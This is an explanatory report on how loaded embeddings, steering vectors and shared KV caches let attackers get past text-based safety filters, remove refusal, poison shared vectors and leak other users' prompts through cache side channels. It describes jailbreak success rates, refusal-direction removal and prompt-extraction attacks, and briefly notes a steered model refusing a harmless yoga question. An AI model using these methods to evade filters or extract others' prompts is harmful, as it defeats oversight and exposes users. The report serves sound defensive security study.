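# Security and monitoring risks of loading model internal states computed by third parties

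## What a model's internal state is and how an outside party's can be loaded

A large language model turns input text into output text by doing arithmetic on long lists of numbers, which are its internal state. In the ordinary case, called native inference, the model that answers has processed the whole input and computed all of those numbers itself.

Much of the software that runs language models can also skip processing a text and start from a loaded state, which is a set of numbers that another program computed earlier, elsewhere or for somebody else. This saves time and money because the model doesn't have to process the original text again. It also creates a security gap, because many checks on a model's input examine text. A loaded state isn't text, so it can influence the model in ways that the recorded text doesn't show. Stored states can also leak information about the text they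 came from.

### From text to answer

One example is Qwen3-4B, a small open model from 2025. A program called a tokenizer first splits the request into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary. The model's configuration file on Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models, lists a vocabulary of 151,936 entries. The model then looks up each number in a learned table and retrieves a row of 2,560 numbers, called the token's embedding.

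From here on the model works only with vectors, and these don't have to come from the table. The documentation for vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving language models, states in *Prompt Embedding Inputs* that a model can process embeddings that match no token in its vocabulary. The table covers only 151,936 points in a space of 2,560 dimensions, so someone who can supply embeddings directly can give the model inputs that no text would produce.

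The embeddings then pass through 36 layers. Each layer takes one vector per token and outputs a revised vector of the same length, called a hidden state. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's hidden state into a score for every vocabulary entry. The serving program uses those scores to pick the next token, appends it to the sequence and repeats the process.

Information moves between tokens in a step called attention. For each token $i$, the layer multiplies the hidden state by three learned matrices and gets a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. It compares the query with the keys of the same token and of all earlier tokens, then averages the values, giving more weight to those whose keys fit the query better. Luo, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Shadow in the Cache*, write the weights as

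$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{t \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_t / \sqrt{d})}$$

where $d$ is the length of a key. The layer then forms the sum $\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} v_j$ and passes it through one more learned matrix. If there are only two tokens to consult and their scaled scores are 2 and 0, the weights come out at about 0.88 and 0.12, so the first token's value dominates the result.

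A layer runs this computation several times in parallel, in units called heads. Qwen3-4B has 32 query heads and 8 key-value heads, so four query heads share each key-value head.

The sum in the formula stops at $i$, so a token's keys and values stay the same whatever text follows it. From the second layer onward, they depend on the text before the token, because the hidden state that produces them already contains information from that text. The same word therefore has different keys and values in two different documents.

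### Prefill, decoding and the cache

A model serves a request in two phases. In the first, prefill, it processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel. In the second, decoding, it generates the answer one token at a time. *LLMs in Cloud* (Noor, Rafee and colleagues, 2026) explains that computing power limits prefill. Decoding depends more on how fast the hardware can move data, because every step reads all the model's weights and the stored history from memory.

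That stored history is the key-value cache, or KV cache. Since the keys and values of earlier tokens never change, the serving program keeps them after prefill and adds one new set at each decoding step. Suppose a prompt has 1,000 tokens and the answer has 100. Without a cache, the model would process 1,000 tokens to produce the first token of the answer, 1,001 for the second and so on, for a total of 104,950. With a cache, it processes every token of the prompt and answer once, except the last, for a total of 1,099. It still has to compare each new query with every stored key, so long contexts remain slower than short ones.

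Later entries in the cache contain information from earlier text, so hiding a passage doesn't remove its effects. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Positions Are Not Facts*. They gave three models 600 short histories in which an update replaced an older fact, such as who created a comic-book character, then asked about the time before the update. When they blocked access to the cached states of the old record, Qwen3-4B still answered 74% of the questions correctly. Its score fell to 32.7% when they recomputed the later states with the old record hidden, keeping the words and positions the same. The other two models' scores fell by about 20 and 38 percentage points.

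In 520 of the 600 cases, the old answer's name still appeared somewhere in the visible text, so the later states probably supplied the link between the question and that name. Although nobody was trying to hide anything, the experiment shows that two caches for identical text can lead a model to different answers.

### How much a cache holds

The size of a cache follows from the model's dimensions. For Qwen3-4B, each token needs

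$$2 \times 36 \times 8 \times 128 \times 2 = 147{,}456 \text{ bytes.}$$

The first 2 stands for keys and values, 36 is the number of layers, 8 the number of key-value heads, 128 the length of each key or value, and the last 2 the bytes per number. These values match the configuration on Hugging Face. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives the same counts of layers and heads, and Zhou and colleagues list 73,728 stored numbers per token for this model, which is the same product without the last 2. At the 40,960 tokens the configuration allows, the cache takes up about 6 gigabytes. Noor and colleagues give a figure of tens of gigabytes for the caches of long sessions on large models.

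A token's ID in the vocabulary fits in three bytes, while its cache entry is roughly 50,000 times larger. In native inference, the larger entry adds no information because the model computes every number in it from the text. But someone who can write to the cache directly can set those numbers to any values the format allows, and most of the possible combinations don't correspond to any text.

Models of similar size can store very different amounts of data per token in their caches. Zhou and colleagues count 262,144 numbers per token for OLMo-2-7B and only 28,672 for Qwen2.5-7B. A cache from one has the wrong shape for the other, so sending caches between different models requires a mapper, a learned function that translates one model's cache into a form another can use.

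### How a state gets in from outside

*Embeddings sent through an interface.* With the right setting switched on, vLLM accepts a table of embeddings in place of text, or mixed with text in a chat message. AWS's *Prompt embeddings on Neuron* explains that another system, such as an image encoder or a document search pipeline, may already have computed the embeddings. NVIDIA also cites privacy, since the customer can convert sensitive text to embeddings before anything reaches the server. Its *Prompt Embeddings* guide for the NIM server software describes an intermediary program that does the conversion. The privacy gain looks small if the embeddings are ordinary ones and the model is public, because the embeddings are then rows of a known table. Luo and colleagues note that anyone who holds the input embeddings can map them precisely back to the vocabulary.

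A steering vector is a vector that the serving program adds to a model's hidden states to shift its behaviour, for example towards a more formal tone. It takes up no room in the prompt and needs no retraining. For one layer of Qwen3-4B it would occupy about 5 kilobytes, so one party can easily compute it and another load it. *Memory Inception* (2026) describes a related technique that encodes short reminders into stored slots, which selected attention heads attend to while the model writes its answer.

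*Caches stored for other requests.* Many requests begin with the same long text, such as a company's instructions or a manual. In prefix caching, the service keeps the KV cache of that opening text and reuses it when a new request starts with exactly the same tokens. Most users of commercial models have already used prefix caching, usually without noticing. OpenAI does it by default, and according to its documentation, the cache holds the keys and values, "not the tokens themselves".

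Reusing cached input saves money and time. OpenAI discounts reused input by up to 95%. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* lists prices for Claude Fable 5.2 of $8 per million tokens of fresh input and $0.20 per million read from the cache. Anthropic's *Prompt caching with Claude*, with figures from the period of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reported that caching a 100,000-token prompt cut the wait for the first word from 11.5 seconds to 2.4.

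In principle, prefix caching doesn't alter the answer. If two requests share their first $S$ tokens, the model would compute the same keys and values for those tokens in both, because nothing after position $S$ can affect them. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HIJACKKV*, state this as an equality between the stored states and the ones that the model would have computed afresh. (In practice Zhou and colleagues warn of small rounding differences between the two ways of computing.)

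The equality depends on correct matching. As vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching* explains, vLLM divides the prompt into blocks and labels each with a hash, a short fingerprint of the block's tokens and everything before them. Identical paragraphs therefore get different labels if the text before them differs. Every picture enters the prompt as a run of the same placeholder token, so vLLM adds a fingerprint of the picture itself.

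*Prefill on another machine.* Prefill and decoding strain hardware in different ways, so some operators run prefill on one machine and send the finished cache to another for decoding. According to vLLM's *Disaggregated Prefilling (experimental)*, this lets operators tune the wait for the first token separately from the pace of later ones and stops long prompts from interrupting answers in progress, but it does not improve total throughput. AWS's *Disaggregated Inference* describes a design in which the decoding server copies the cache directly from the prefill server's memory. It then generates the whole answer from the cache, including the first token, without running prefill on the prompt.

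*Caches sent by other agents.* Agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps, often work in teams and write messages to one another. In a latent handoff, an agent passes on its internal state instead of a message. This conveys more information, because a written message reduces the sender's state to a string of tokens, while the cache keeps the keys and values behind them. The receiver also avoids a prefill.

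### What a text filter takes for granted

A text filter is a program or model that reads the text of an input and blocks or flags it. It usually runs when a request enters a service, while the request is still a string of characters. Let $S(x)$ be the internal state that the model would compute from a text $x$. When the filter approves $x$, it approves letting the model answer from $S(x)$. If the model instead answers from a different state, $S'$, the approval is relevant to the answer only to the extent that $S'$ matches $S(x)$.

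The match is automatic in native inference, but it becomes an assumption when a state is loaded. How safe that assumption is depends on the loading route.

| Route | Text that a filter can check | What must hold for the verdict to carry over |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings through an interface | Often none | The embeddings are the table rows for the checked text |
| Steering vector | The prompt, without the vector | The shift in behaviour, which the vector causes by design, is harmless for this prompt |
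| Prefix cache | The full prompt | The lookup found the state of exactly this prefix, and nobody altered it in storage |
| Prefill on another machine | The full prompt | The other machine ran the right model on this prompt, and the cache arrived intact |
| Cache from another agent | None, or the sender's own account | The cache is what the receiving model would compute from that account |

Dynamo, NVIDIA's software for running models across many machines, illustrates the first row. According to NVIDIA's *Prompt Embeddings* page, if a request contains both a text prompt and embeddings, the server uses the embeddings and ignores the text. A filter that checked only the text field could therefore approve a harmless sentence that the model never receives.

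Even if $S'$ equals $S(x)$, loading it is no safer than native inference. A filter can wrongly pass a harmful prompt, and an accurate cache of that prompt is as harmful as the prompt itself. The obvious way to check for a match is to compute $S(x)$ and compare, but that requires the prefill that loading was meant to avoid.

### Who could do harm

Four kinds of people could exploit a loaded state, and they differ mainly in how much of it they can touch.

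The sender of a state chooses every number in it. Servers check incoming embeddings only for format. NVIDIA's checks cover the encoding, the size (at most 10 megabytes), the data type and the length of the vectors. Well-formed but malicious embeddings would pass all of these checks. vLLM tells operators to enable embedding inputs only for trusted users, but the stated risk is a crash from data of the wrong shape, not misbehaviour by the model.

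Someone who *carries or stores* the state, such as a cloud company or an intruder on the internal network, sits between an honest sender and an honest receiver. Luo and colleagues report that services typically encrypt the traffic between user and server but move and store the caches unencrypted, because encrypting gigabytes of numbers would slow the answers down too much. They study a provider who reads caches to recover users' prompts. Someone could also change the caches, and the default settings of common software do little to prevent it. vLLM's *Security* guide describes the transfer of caches between machines as insecure by default and tells operators to put those machines on an isolated network.

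*Another tenant*, meaning another customer of the same service, has no access to the machines but shares their caches. vLLM lets requests reuse one another's cached prefixes unless they carry a secret value called a salt, which limits reuse to requests with the same salt. Without salts, a tenant can time the responses for hints of what others have sent. vLLM also lets callers choose their own identifiers for pictures and recordings. If two callers choose the same identifier, the second can get an answer based on the first caller's file.

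The weakest attacker can *only supply text*. This attacker could write a web page or email that an agent will read and plant instructions in it to override the user's task, which is called indirect prompt injection. In native inference, those instructions go through a filter as text, so the filter may catch them. If the agent that read the page passes on only its cache, a text filter at the next agent has no text to examine.

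A tenant may also be limited to submitting text prompts, which the service processes and stores in the ordinary way. Zhang and colleagues assume this kind of attacker, who can't read or change the cache, the model or the victim's request. They conclude that prefix caching is secure against such an attacker, since the victim's own words determine every state that a match can return. This guarantee doesn't hold for position-independent reuse, a newer and faster method that reuses the cache of a matching passage regardless of the text before it.

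## 2023 to 2025: Changing behaviour through vectors instead of words

From 2023 onward, researchers changed how language models behave by writing vectors into their internal states. Some wanted to make models more useful, and others wanted to break their safety training. Most ran open models on their own machines and used vectors they had made themselves, but their experiments still show how much a vector can change a model's behaviour while the input text stays the same.

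### Adding a direction

Activation steering is the use of steering vectors. To make one, a researcher runs the model on two sets of texts, one that shows some trait and one that lacks it, and records the hidden states at one layer. The steering vector is the difference between the two averages:

$$v = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x \in P} h(x) - \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x \in N} h(x)$$

Here $P$ is the set of texts with the trait, $N$ the set without it, $|P|$ and $|N|$ the number of texts in each, and $h(x)$ the hidden state for text $x$. When the model handles a new request, the serving program changes the hidden states at that layer to

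$$h' = h + a v$$

where $h$ is the state the model computed, $h'$ is the state that goes on to the next layer, and $a$ is a number that sets the strength. A negative $a$ pushes the model away from the trait.

*Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) gave an early demonstration by steering a model towards the topic of weddings. The probability of the token "bride" rose by 500% on average. The tokens that became less likely had no obvious theme, and their probabilities changed much less.

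The subtraction isolates a trait only if the two sets of texts differ in nothing else. They often also differ in length, syntax or answer format, and *AutoLexSteer* (2026) warns that the vector may capture those differences instead. The effects of steering also vary a lot between traits. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) cites several earlier findings that steering is often unreliable and sometimes counterproductive. A vector labelled "formal tone" may therefore have a weaker effect on tone than its maker intended, or change other behaviour as well.

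### The refusal direction

Safety training teaches chat models to decline harmful requests. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found that a single vector could switch this behaviour off. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, they studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they subtracted the average hidden state on harmless instructions from the average on harmful ones, and picked the candidate vector that controlled refusal best.

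Erasing the direction from the hidden states made the models refuse far fewer of 100 harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless requests as well. For example, when Gemma 7B was asked for three health benefits of yoga with the direction added, it replied that it couldn't provide the information because yoga could be dangerous.

Erasing the direction during a run is mathematically equivalent to a small permanent edit of the weights, so anyone who holds the weights can make a copy that rarely refuses. Many such copies are now on Hugging Face, according to *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026).

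The 2024 test results already limited the claim that refusal depends on one direction. Without a system prompt (the standing instructions an operator puts before every conversation), an edited Llama-2 7B gave harmful answers to 79.9% of requests. With its default system prompt, which contains safety guidelines, it gave harmful answers to 22.6%. The edited Qwen models showed no such gap.

*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found whole regions of directions that control refusal, with up to five dimensions, in every model it tested. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 categories of refusal, including refusals for safety and refusals because the model lacks an ability. Each category had its own direction, but steering along any of them led to much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and wrongly refusing harmless ones.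 *Minionese* (2026) summarises evidence that models encode harmfulness separately from refusal. If so, a model could still represent a request as harmful while answering it.

These findings leave the security problem in place. Refusal may involve several directions, but an attacker needs only one that works.

Young tested whether newer models better resist having their refusal removed, using five pairs of older and newer open models and 972 harmful prompts. After direction-based removal, the newer model's refusal rate ranged from 1 percentage point below the older one's to 37 points above it. With a method that doesn't use a direction, the range was 26 points below to 34 above. Only one pair, from the OLMo family, showed an increase that clearly exceeded the variation between runs. The 2024 result is therefore still relevant to current open models, though how easily refusal can be removed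 depends on the model and the method.

### Inputs that no text can produce

Steering changes activations in the middle of a model. An attacker can also act at the input by supplying embeddings directly, and these don't have to match any token. An adversarial embedding is a vector that an attacker has tuned to produce a particular behaviour. A sequence of these vectors placed next to ordinary text is often called a soft prompt.

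The attacker's search is much easier when embeddings don't have to match tokens in the vocabulary. An attacker who works with text has to swap whole tokens, while one who works with embeddings can adjust every number a little at a time in the direction that makes the wanted answer more likely.

In *Soft Prompt Threats*, Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024) attacked four open models by adding adversarial embeddings after harmful instructions written in ordinary text. They left the models' weights unchanged. When they tuned the embeddings separately for each instruction and counted an instruction as a success if any attempt worked, the success rate was 100% on three models and at least 99.4% on the fourth, Vicuna. The attack was about 10,000 times faster than comparable attacks through text.

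Embeddings tuned on one set of instructions also worked on others. Schwinn and colleagues tuned a single soft prompt for Llama 2 on a quarter of their harmful instructions and tried it on the rest, where it succeeded 93.6% of the time. Fine-tuning the model to remove its safety training reached 88.8% and needed four times as much memory. Both rates come from searching the answers for typical refusal phrases, so they don't show whether the answers were correct or useful. A separate classifier rated answers from three of the four models as significantly more toxic under attack.

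The same team tried to recover knowledge of the Harry Potter books from a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget them. This version scored 3.6% on 55 questions about the books, against 34.5% for the original model. Adversarial embeddings raised the score to as much as 30.9%, but this counted a question as answered if the right answer appeared in any of many attempts. Sampling 100 answers to the plain question got 27.8%, so most of the recovery didn't require adversarial embeddings.

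At the time, this threat came mainly from people running open models themselves. Schwinn and colleagues point out that most commercial services accepted only natural language. An operator who enables embedding inputs in vLLM or NVIDIA's server software now lets remote users supply vectors directly too. Those inputs have also had software flaws.

Services that accept images gave outsiders a partial version of this freedom earlier. A model that handles images has a vision encoder, a network that turns an image into vectors the language model can process alongside token embeddings. These vectors needn't match any word. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini and Nasr, 2023) showed that altering an image could easily make such models produce harmful output, while the automated text attacks of the day were too weak to work reliably. Schwinn and colleagues cite a stronger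 text attack from later that year, with success rates of 56% on Llama 2 and 99% on Vicuna.

*Jailbreak in pieces* (2023) describes an attack that splits a harmful request between text and an image. The text asks a vague question about how to make "these stuff", and the image supplies the forbidden subject. The image looks harmless to a person, but its embedding resembles that of the harmful subject. The attacker needs access to the vision encoder to prepare the image, but not to the language model. The attack exploits a gap in safety training, which had taught the models to refuse harmful requests in text. A text filter would examine only the vague question.

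Early image attacks often failed on models other than the one they were designed for. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports much better transfer, so keeping a model's weights secret protects it less than before.

In an image attack, the service receives a picture it can inspect and computes the embedding itself. If a customer sends image embeddings instead, the service has no picture, and the vectors may be ones that the encoder could not produce.

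### Steering that weakens safety by accident

A steering vector can weaken a model's safety even if everyone involved means well. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) used harmless data to make one vector to stop models refusing innocent requests and another to make them answer in JSON, a standard data format. The first reduced Gemma 7B's refusals of harmless requests from 18% to 1%, and the second raised Llama 2's share of valid JSON answers from 61% to 74%.

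It also became easier to jailbreak the steered models, that is, to bypass their safety training with a crafted prompt. Xiong and colleagues tested 400 harmful requests, with attackers who could only send text and read the replies. When automated programs kept rewording the requests, the attacks' success rate reached nearly 99% in some cases. According to the researchers, both vectors make a refusal less likely in the first few words of an answer, and a model that has begun to comply tends to continue.

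Steering towards other traits can make a model more or less likely to comply with harmful requests. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, steered six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters towards traits such as sycophancy and openness, then sent them 100 harmful requests. Without a jailbreak, steering usually changed the share of requests the models complied with by less than 15 percentage points. With simple jailbreak templates, the changes ranged from a rise of 57 points to a fall of 50. Some vectors that strengthened refusal also made a model reject more harmless requests.

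The angle between a trait's vector and the refusal direction predicted the vector's effect on safety much better than the trait's name, which was a poor guide. Li and colleagues measured this angle with cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. In tests with one of the jailbreak templates, cosine similarity explained at least 85% of the variation between vectors in five of the six models, but almost none in the smallest.

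This suggests a repair, which is to remove the part of the steering vector that lies along the refusal direction:

$$v_{\text{clean}} = v - (v \cdot \hat{r})\,\hat{r}$$

Here $\hat{r}$ is the refusal direction scaled to length 1. For example, if $v$ is $(3, 4)$ and $\hat{r}$ is $(1, 0)$, the cleaned vector is $(0, 4)$. Cleaning removes the component along the refusal direction and leaves the rest unchanged.

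When Li and colleagues applied the repair, the average effect on jailbreak success shrank by only 11 to 25%, depending on the model. They suggest that refusal may involve more than one direction and that later layers may restore the component the repair removed. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) instead searches each steering vector for the part that causes the damage and removes it while keeping the intended effect.

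### Vectors from strangers

People already share steering vectors. *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* (Aidakhmetov, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2026) lists ready-made vectors on Hugging Face for several popular open models, and notes that llama.cpp, a widely used program for running models on one's own computer, has a built-in option for loading a downloaded vector. The paper describes this exchange of vectors as small compared with the sharing of whole models. The toolkit in *EasyEdit2* (2025) also comes with a library of vectors for purposes such as controlling sentiment.

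One study examined an attacker who publishes a package for a harmless trait, such as answering in Spanish. The package contains example texts, the vector computed from them, a recommended strength and a certificate that lets the user check that the vector comes from those texts. The check passes, but the attacker has replaced a few words in the texts, mostly with near-synonyms, so that a correct calculation produces a harmful vector.

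Aidakhmetov and colleagues tested four traits on each of two small models. The attacker changed about 6% of the words they were free to alter. The clean vectors were almost perpendicular to the direction that suppresses refusal, with cosines of at most 0.10 in absolute value, while the poisoned vectors had cosines of 0.22 to 0.59. The models complied with 20 to 55% of harmful requests when a poisoned vector was loaded. With the clean version, they complied with fewer than 11% in seven of the eight cases.

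A careful user would have found little wrong. The vectors made from altered texts produced the advertised trait about as well as the clean ones, except in one case where even the clean vector rarely worked. Claude Sonnet 4.5, asked to look for harmful or tampered entries, flagged 17 of the 960 altered texts. The certificate did not help either, because it verifies the calculation, and the tampering was in the texts.

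The repair that Li and colleagues had tried on ordinary vectors did help. Removing the refusal component from the poisoned vectors closed on average 82% of the gap in success rate between poisoned and clean ones. An attacker who knows about the defence could keep the overlap with the refusal direction small, but in the strongest case this recovered at most 9% of the effect that the defence had removed. The repair probably works so much better here because this attack was designed around that one direction, while accidental damage has no single target. The 82% figure is therefore weak evidence about attacks that use another direction. Both models were also small, with at most 8 billion parameters.

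Attackers may have aims other than weakening refusal. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Steering for Safety, Hijacking for Profit*, built a plugin that strengthens a model's refusals, as advertised, but also promotes a chosen brand when someone asks a shopping question. With the plugin, Llama-3.1-8B named Coca-Cola in 97.8% of its answers to neutral consumer questions, up from 26.7%. Its refusals of harmful requests rose from 84% to 98%, so a test of the advertised function would have made the plugin look good.

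The headline figure may overstate the attack's effect because it counts any mention of the brand as a success, even if the model would have named it anyway. One unmodified model mentioned Nike in 60% of its answers. Yan and colleagues also report that a defence applied while the model runs cut the success rate by 80% in the one configuration they evaluated.

The same team examined eight software packages for steering. None verified a digital signature or a hash, so a user couldn't tell whether someone had replaced a vector after its author published it. The poisoned packages of Aidakhmetov and colleagues would pass even these checks, because their author is the attacker.

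Little published evidence exists about harm from shared vectors outside the laboratory. Both teams built their malicious examples themselves, and neither reports finding one in circulation. Their work shows that the attack is feasible and that the usual checks would miss it, but how often anyone tries it is unknown.

### Steering through the cache

Activation steering usually has to continue while the model writes, with the program adding the vector again at every new token. Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025), in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, showed that one change to the KV cache can be enough. After prefill, they add vectors to the stored key and value of a single token in each layer:

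$$K' = K + b\,S_K, \qquad V' = V + c\,S_V$$

Here $K$ and $V$ are the stored key and value, $S_K$ and $S_V$ are the steering vectors for them, and $b$ and $c$ set the strengths. The steering vectors again come from contrasting examples. The model then generates its answer as usual, and every new token can attend to the altered entry.

Belitsky and colleagues tried to make small models reason step by step using cache steering. They tested six models on four sets of reasoning questions, for 24 combinations. Cache steering improved the score in 20 of them when the models always chose the most likely next token, but in only 14 when the models sampled their answers at random. It beat a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning in 13 of the 24, so it improves reasoning about as well as the prompt does.

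The method is attractive partly because it is stable. A vector added to a hidden state passes through all the later layers, and repeated additions can build up until the text becomes incoherent. Changes to the stored keys and values don't build up in that way, because the stored keys and values don't go through the layers again.

The main security difference between the two methods is the access they require. Steering at every step requires control of the program while it runs, but steering through the cache only requires changing a stored file or a transfer once, between prefill and decoding. Anyone who carries or stores caches for others can make that change.

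*Knowledge Packs* (2026) applies steering only to the stored values in the KV cache. It notes that "no text produces this KV state", so the result is a working example of a cache that matches no prompt.

Much of the effect of Aidakhmetov and colleagues' poisoned vectors also came through the cache. In the main experiments, the team added the vector only during prefill, then let the model answer without further steering. After the first token, the vector could influence the answer only through the cached keys and values and the words already written. A service that received such a cache from another machine could therefore produce harmful answers without running any steering software itself.

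### Does the attacker already control the model?

An obvious objection to much of this research is that someone who can put arbitrary vectors into a model seems to control it already, so it's no surprise that safety training fails.

The objection is right about a person running an open model alone, who could fine-tune the model, edit its weights or download a copy that someone else has already edited. Schwinn and colleagues assume an attacker with complete access to the model, where their attack mainly saves time and memory. The same is true of attacks that use the refusal direction. These results are evidence of how fragile safety training is, and they matter for decisions about releasing weights, but they don't give an outsider control over anyone else's system.

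The objection fails when the person who chooses the numbers doesn't run the model. A customer who sends embeddings to a service can't change its weights or switch off its filters, but the embeddings may let the customer do what the filters were meant to prevent. Someone who shares a vector has no access to the computers of the people who download it, and an agent that sends its cache to another agent doesn't control the receiver. Researchers have since steered agents through such caches. In all these cases, accepting the numbers gives the sender new influence over the model.

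Such a sender usually needs a copy of the model to prepare the attack. This is a real obstacle unless the model is open, in which case it is a small one because the sender can download the same weights that the service runs. Aidakhmetov and colleagues therefore limit their claims to open models.

The objection doesn't apply to the accidental cases. In the experiments of Xiong and colleagues, the operator kept full control and chose the vector, while the attacker could only enter text. The operator's vector still made the model easier to attack.

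### Training models to withstand altered states

If altered internal states can defeat safety training, developers could include them in the training. Latent adversarial training does this by disturbing the model's hidden states to push it towards harmful behaviour and training it to behave well anyway. This also avoids the work of finding large numbers of attack prompts.

*Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) reported that the method made models harder to jailbreak with little effect on ordinary use. The tests used direct harmful requests and five kinds of attack, all of which work through text, for example by rewording a request, adding a tuned string of characters or writing the opening of the model's answer. The training altered internal states, but none of the tests used internal states supplied by an outsider.

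Early versions of the method covered a limited range of harmful behaviour, which left gaps that real jailbreaks could use. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a version that generates more varied failures during training, without needing to know the attacks in advance. The paper reports substantially better resistance to jailbreaks, without excessive refusals of requests that only look harmful.

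Attacks on the refusal direction provide a more direct test, because the attacker changes the model's internals. The results in Young's literature review are mixed. In one study, training Llama-3-8B while disturbing its refusal direction cut the success rate of the corresponding attack from 53% to 10%. In another, an attacker who could try many edits and keep the best succeeded 79 to 98% of the time on models with fine-tuning defences, compared with 99% with no defence.

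An operator who accepts vectors from outside is closer to the second situation. The sender can download an open model, including its defences, try vectors on it in private and send only the one that works. Schwinn and colleagues put no limit on the size of their adversarial embeddings, and a server that checks only the format of incoming vectors doesn't limit their size either.

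## 2024 to 2026: What shared caches reveal about other users

A key-value cache can also reveal what people have written. Another customer of the same service may notice that a response used a stored cache and conclude that somebody had already sent the same text. Someone who obtains the cache itself can often reconstruct the text word for word.

### Fast answers as a clue

A side channel is an unintended signal, such as timing, that reveals something about the data a system handles. Prefix caching creates one because a prompt whose opening is already stored gets a faster answer. Suppose a bank puts the same confidential instructions at the start of every request, and its provider shares caches between customers. A competitor who finds what looks like a leaked copy can submit it to the same provider. If the answer starts unusually quickly, somebody else has probably sent the same text recently,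 which suggests the copy is genuine.

A cache match only confirms a guess, so an attacker has to guess unknown text piece by piece, and the match ends at the first wrong token.

*I Know What You Asked* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) showed in a laboratory that an attacker can use a shared cache to guess another user's prompt. The experiment ran Llama 2 13B on a single GPU with SGLang, an open-source serving program. The attacker used a second language model to generate likely guesses. When several requests are waiting, SGLang starts with the one that matches the most cached text, so the order of the answers showed which guess was closest.

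With no prior knowledge, the attack recovered 899 of 1,000 instruction prompts in full. It recovered only 56 of 180 prompts from an online marketplace, where odd symbols and typing errors made the text harder to guess. The 95% success rate in the paper's summary includes partial recoveries.

An attacker who knew part of the prompt needed far fewer requests. Finding one token in a question about the Frankish Kingdom took 4,093 requests without background knowledge and 24 with it. In another case, the attacker knew the template of a request for a fitness plan and needed 60 requests to learn the user's gender, age, weight and height.

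The attack depends on the victim's cache staying in memory. It recovered less text when Wu and colleagues simulated more than 200 users or gave the server less than 70 gigabytes of memory. A commercial service also spreads requests over many machines, so a guess may reach one that doesn't hold the victim's cache. The team did not test this.

### The audit of commercial services

In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 17 commercial providers in September and October 2024. They compared response times for new random prompts with those for prompts whose opening they had already sent. In some tests, they had sent the opening from a different account. They counted a difference only if chance would produce it less than once in 100 million tests.

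The team detected caching at eight providers. At seven of them (Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate), unrelated customers shared caches. At OpenAI and Azure, the sharing affected an embedding model, which turns text into vectors for uses such as search. OpenAI's chat model GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku shared caches only within a customer's organisation, as the companies' documentation stated.

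Gu and colleagues reported their findings to the providers in October 2024. At least five made changes, such as ending cache sharing between organisations or updating their documentation, and OpenAI fixed its embedding model before the paper came out.

The audit's timing tests could miss caches. They found no difference in DeepSeek's response times, even though its responses listed how many tokens came from its cache. Those counts showed that DeepSeek kept each user's cache separate.

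Gu and colleagues also tried to extract prompts and failed. They couldn't reliably detect one additional cached token, and each guess entered the cache, which spoiled later measurements. Luo and colleagues add that vLLM stores caches in blocks of 16 tokens by default, so an attacker must guess a whole block correctly. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, an attacker who knows nothing about the block faces $10^{80}$ combinations. One who knows the template and lacks only an age or a name has far fewer to try.

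### Customers behind the same account

Many developers reach models through a relay, a service that forwards requests to several providers. If the relay uses one account for all its users, the provider treats them as a single customer and lets them share a cache.

In *CacheProbe*, Fahey (2026) tested whether separate accounts shared cached text, using one model each from OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks. The tests ran in November and December 2025. He found no sharing when two accounts contacted the providers directly, but found it at all three providers when the accounts went through the default setup of OpenRouter, a popular relay. Groq served cached text to the second account every time, while OpenAI did so in 4.8% of requests. The sharing stopped when customers gave OpenRouter their own provider keys.

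At Groq and OpenAI, the evidence came from billing data instead of timing. Because cached input is cheaper, many providers' responses include the number of tokens that came from the cache. This count is more precise than a response time, which varies with network delays and server load.

In *KeyPooling*, Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in five open-source relay programs. None gave each customer a separate provider account by default. With a shared account, all five let one customer detect another's cached text at both OpenAI and Anthropic.

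The team also examined 28 popular models on OpenRouter in the summer of 2026. Twelve, which received about a third of the traffic to eligible models, showed cache sharing between accounts on at least one route. One showed none on the route tested, and tests of the other 15 were either inconclusive or not run.

Sun, Cai and colleagues went further than the 2024 audit. On one commercial route, they recovered, token by token, a short text they had sent from another account. The text had only eight positions with four possible words each, so the result is far from reading an arbitrary prompt, but it shows that a real service can leak more than a yes or no.

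Current isolation rules make the problem hard for relays to avoid. According to Sun, Cai and colleagues, OpenAI separates caches by organisation. Anthropic separates them by workspace, a subdivision of an organisation, except for Claude on Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud, where separation is only by organisation. An organisation can have at most 100 workspaces, so a relay with more than 100 customers on one Anthropic account can't give each customer a separate workspace.

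A relay can instead attach a label for each customer that becomes part of the cache lookup, much like vLLM's salt. The team tested this at one provider in 15 randomised trials. Two customers shared a cache in all five trials where they had the same account and label, and in none of the ten where either differed. However, the provider's documentation did not guarantee that the label would control access. Every program on the route must also preserve the label. In a test with two relays in a row, one overwrote the customer's identity and the sharing returned.

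### Caches of retrieved documents

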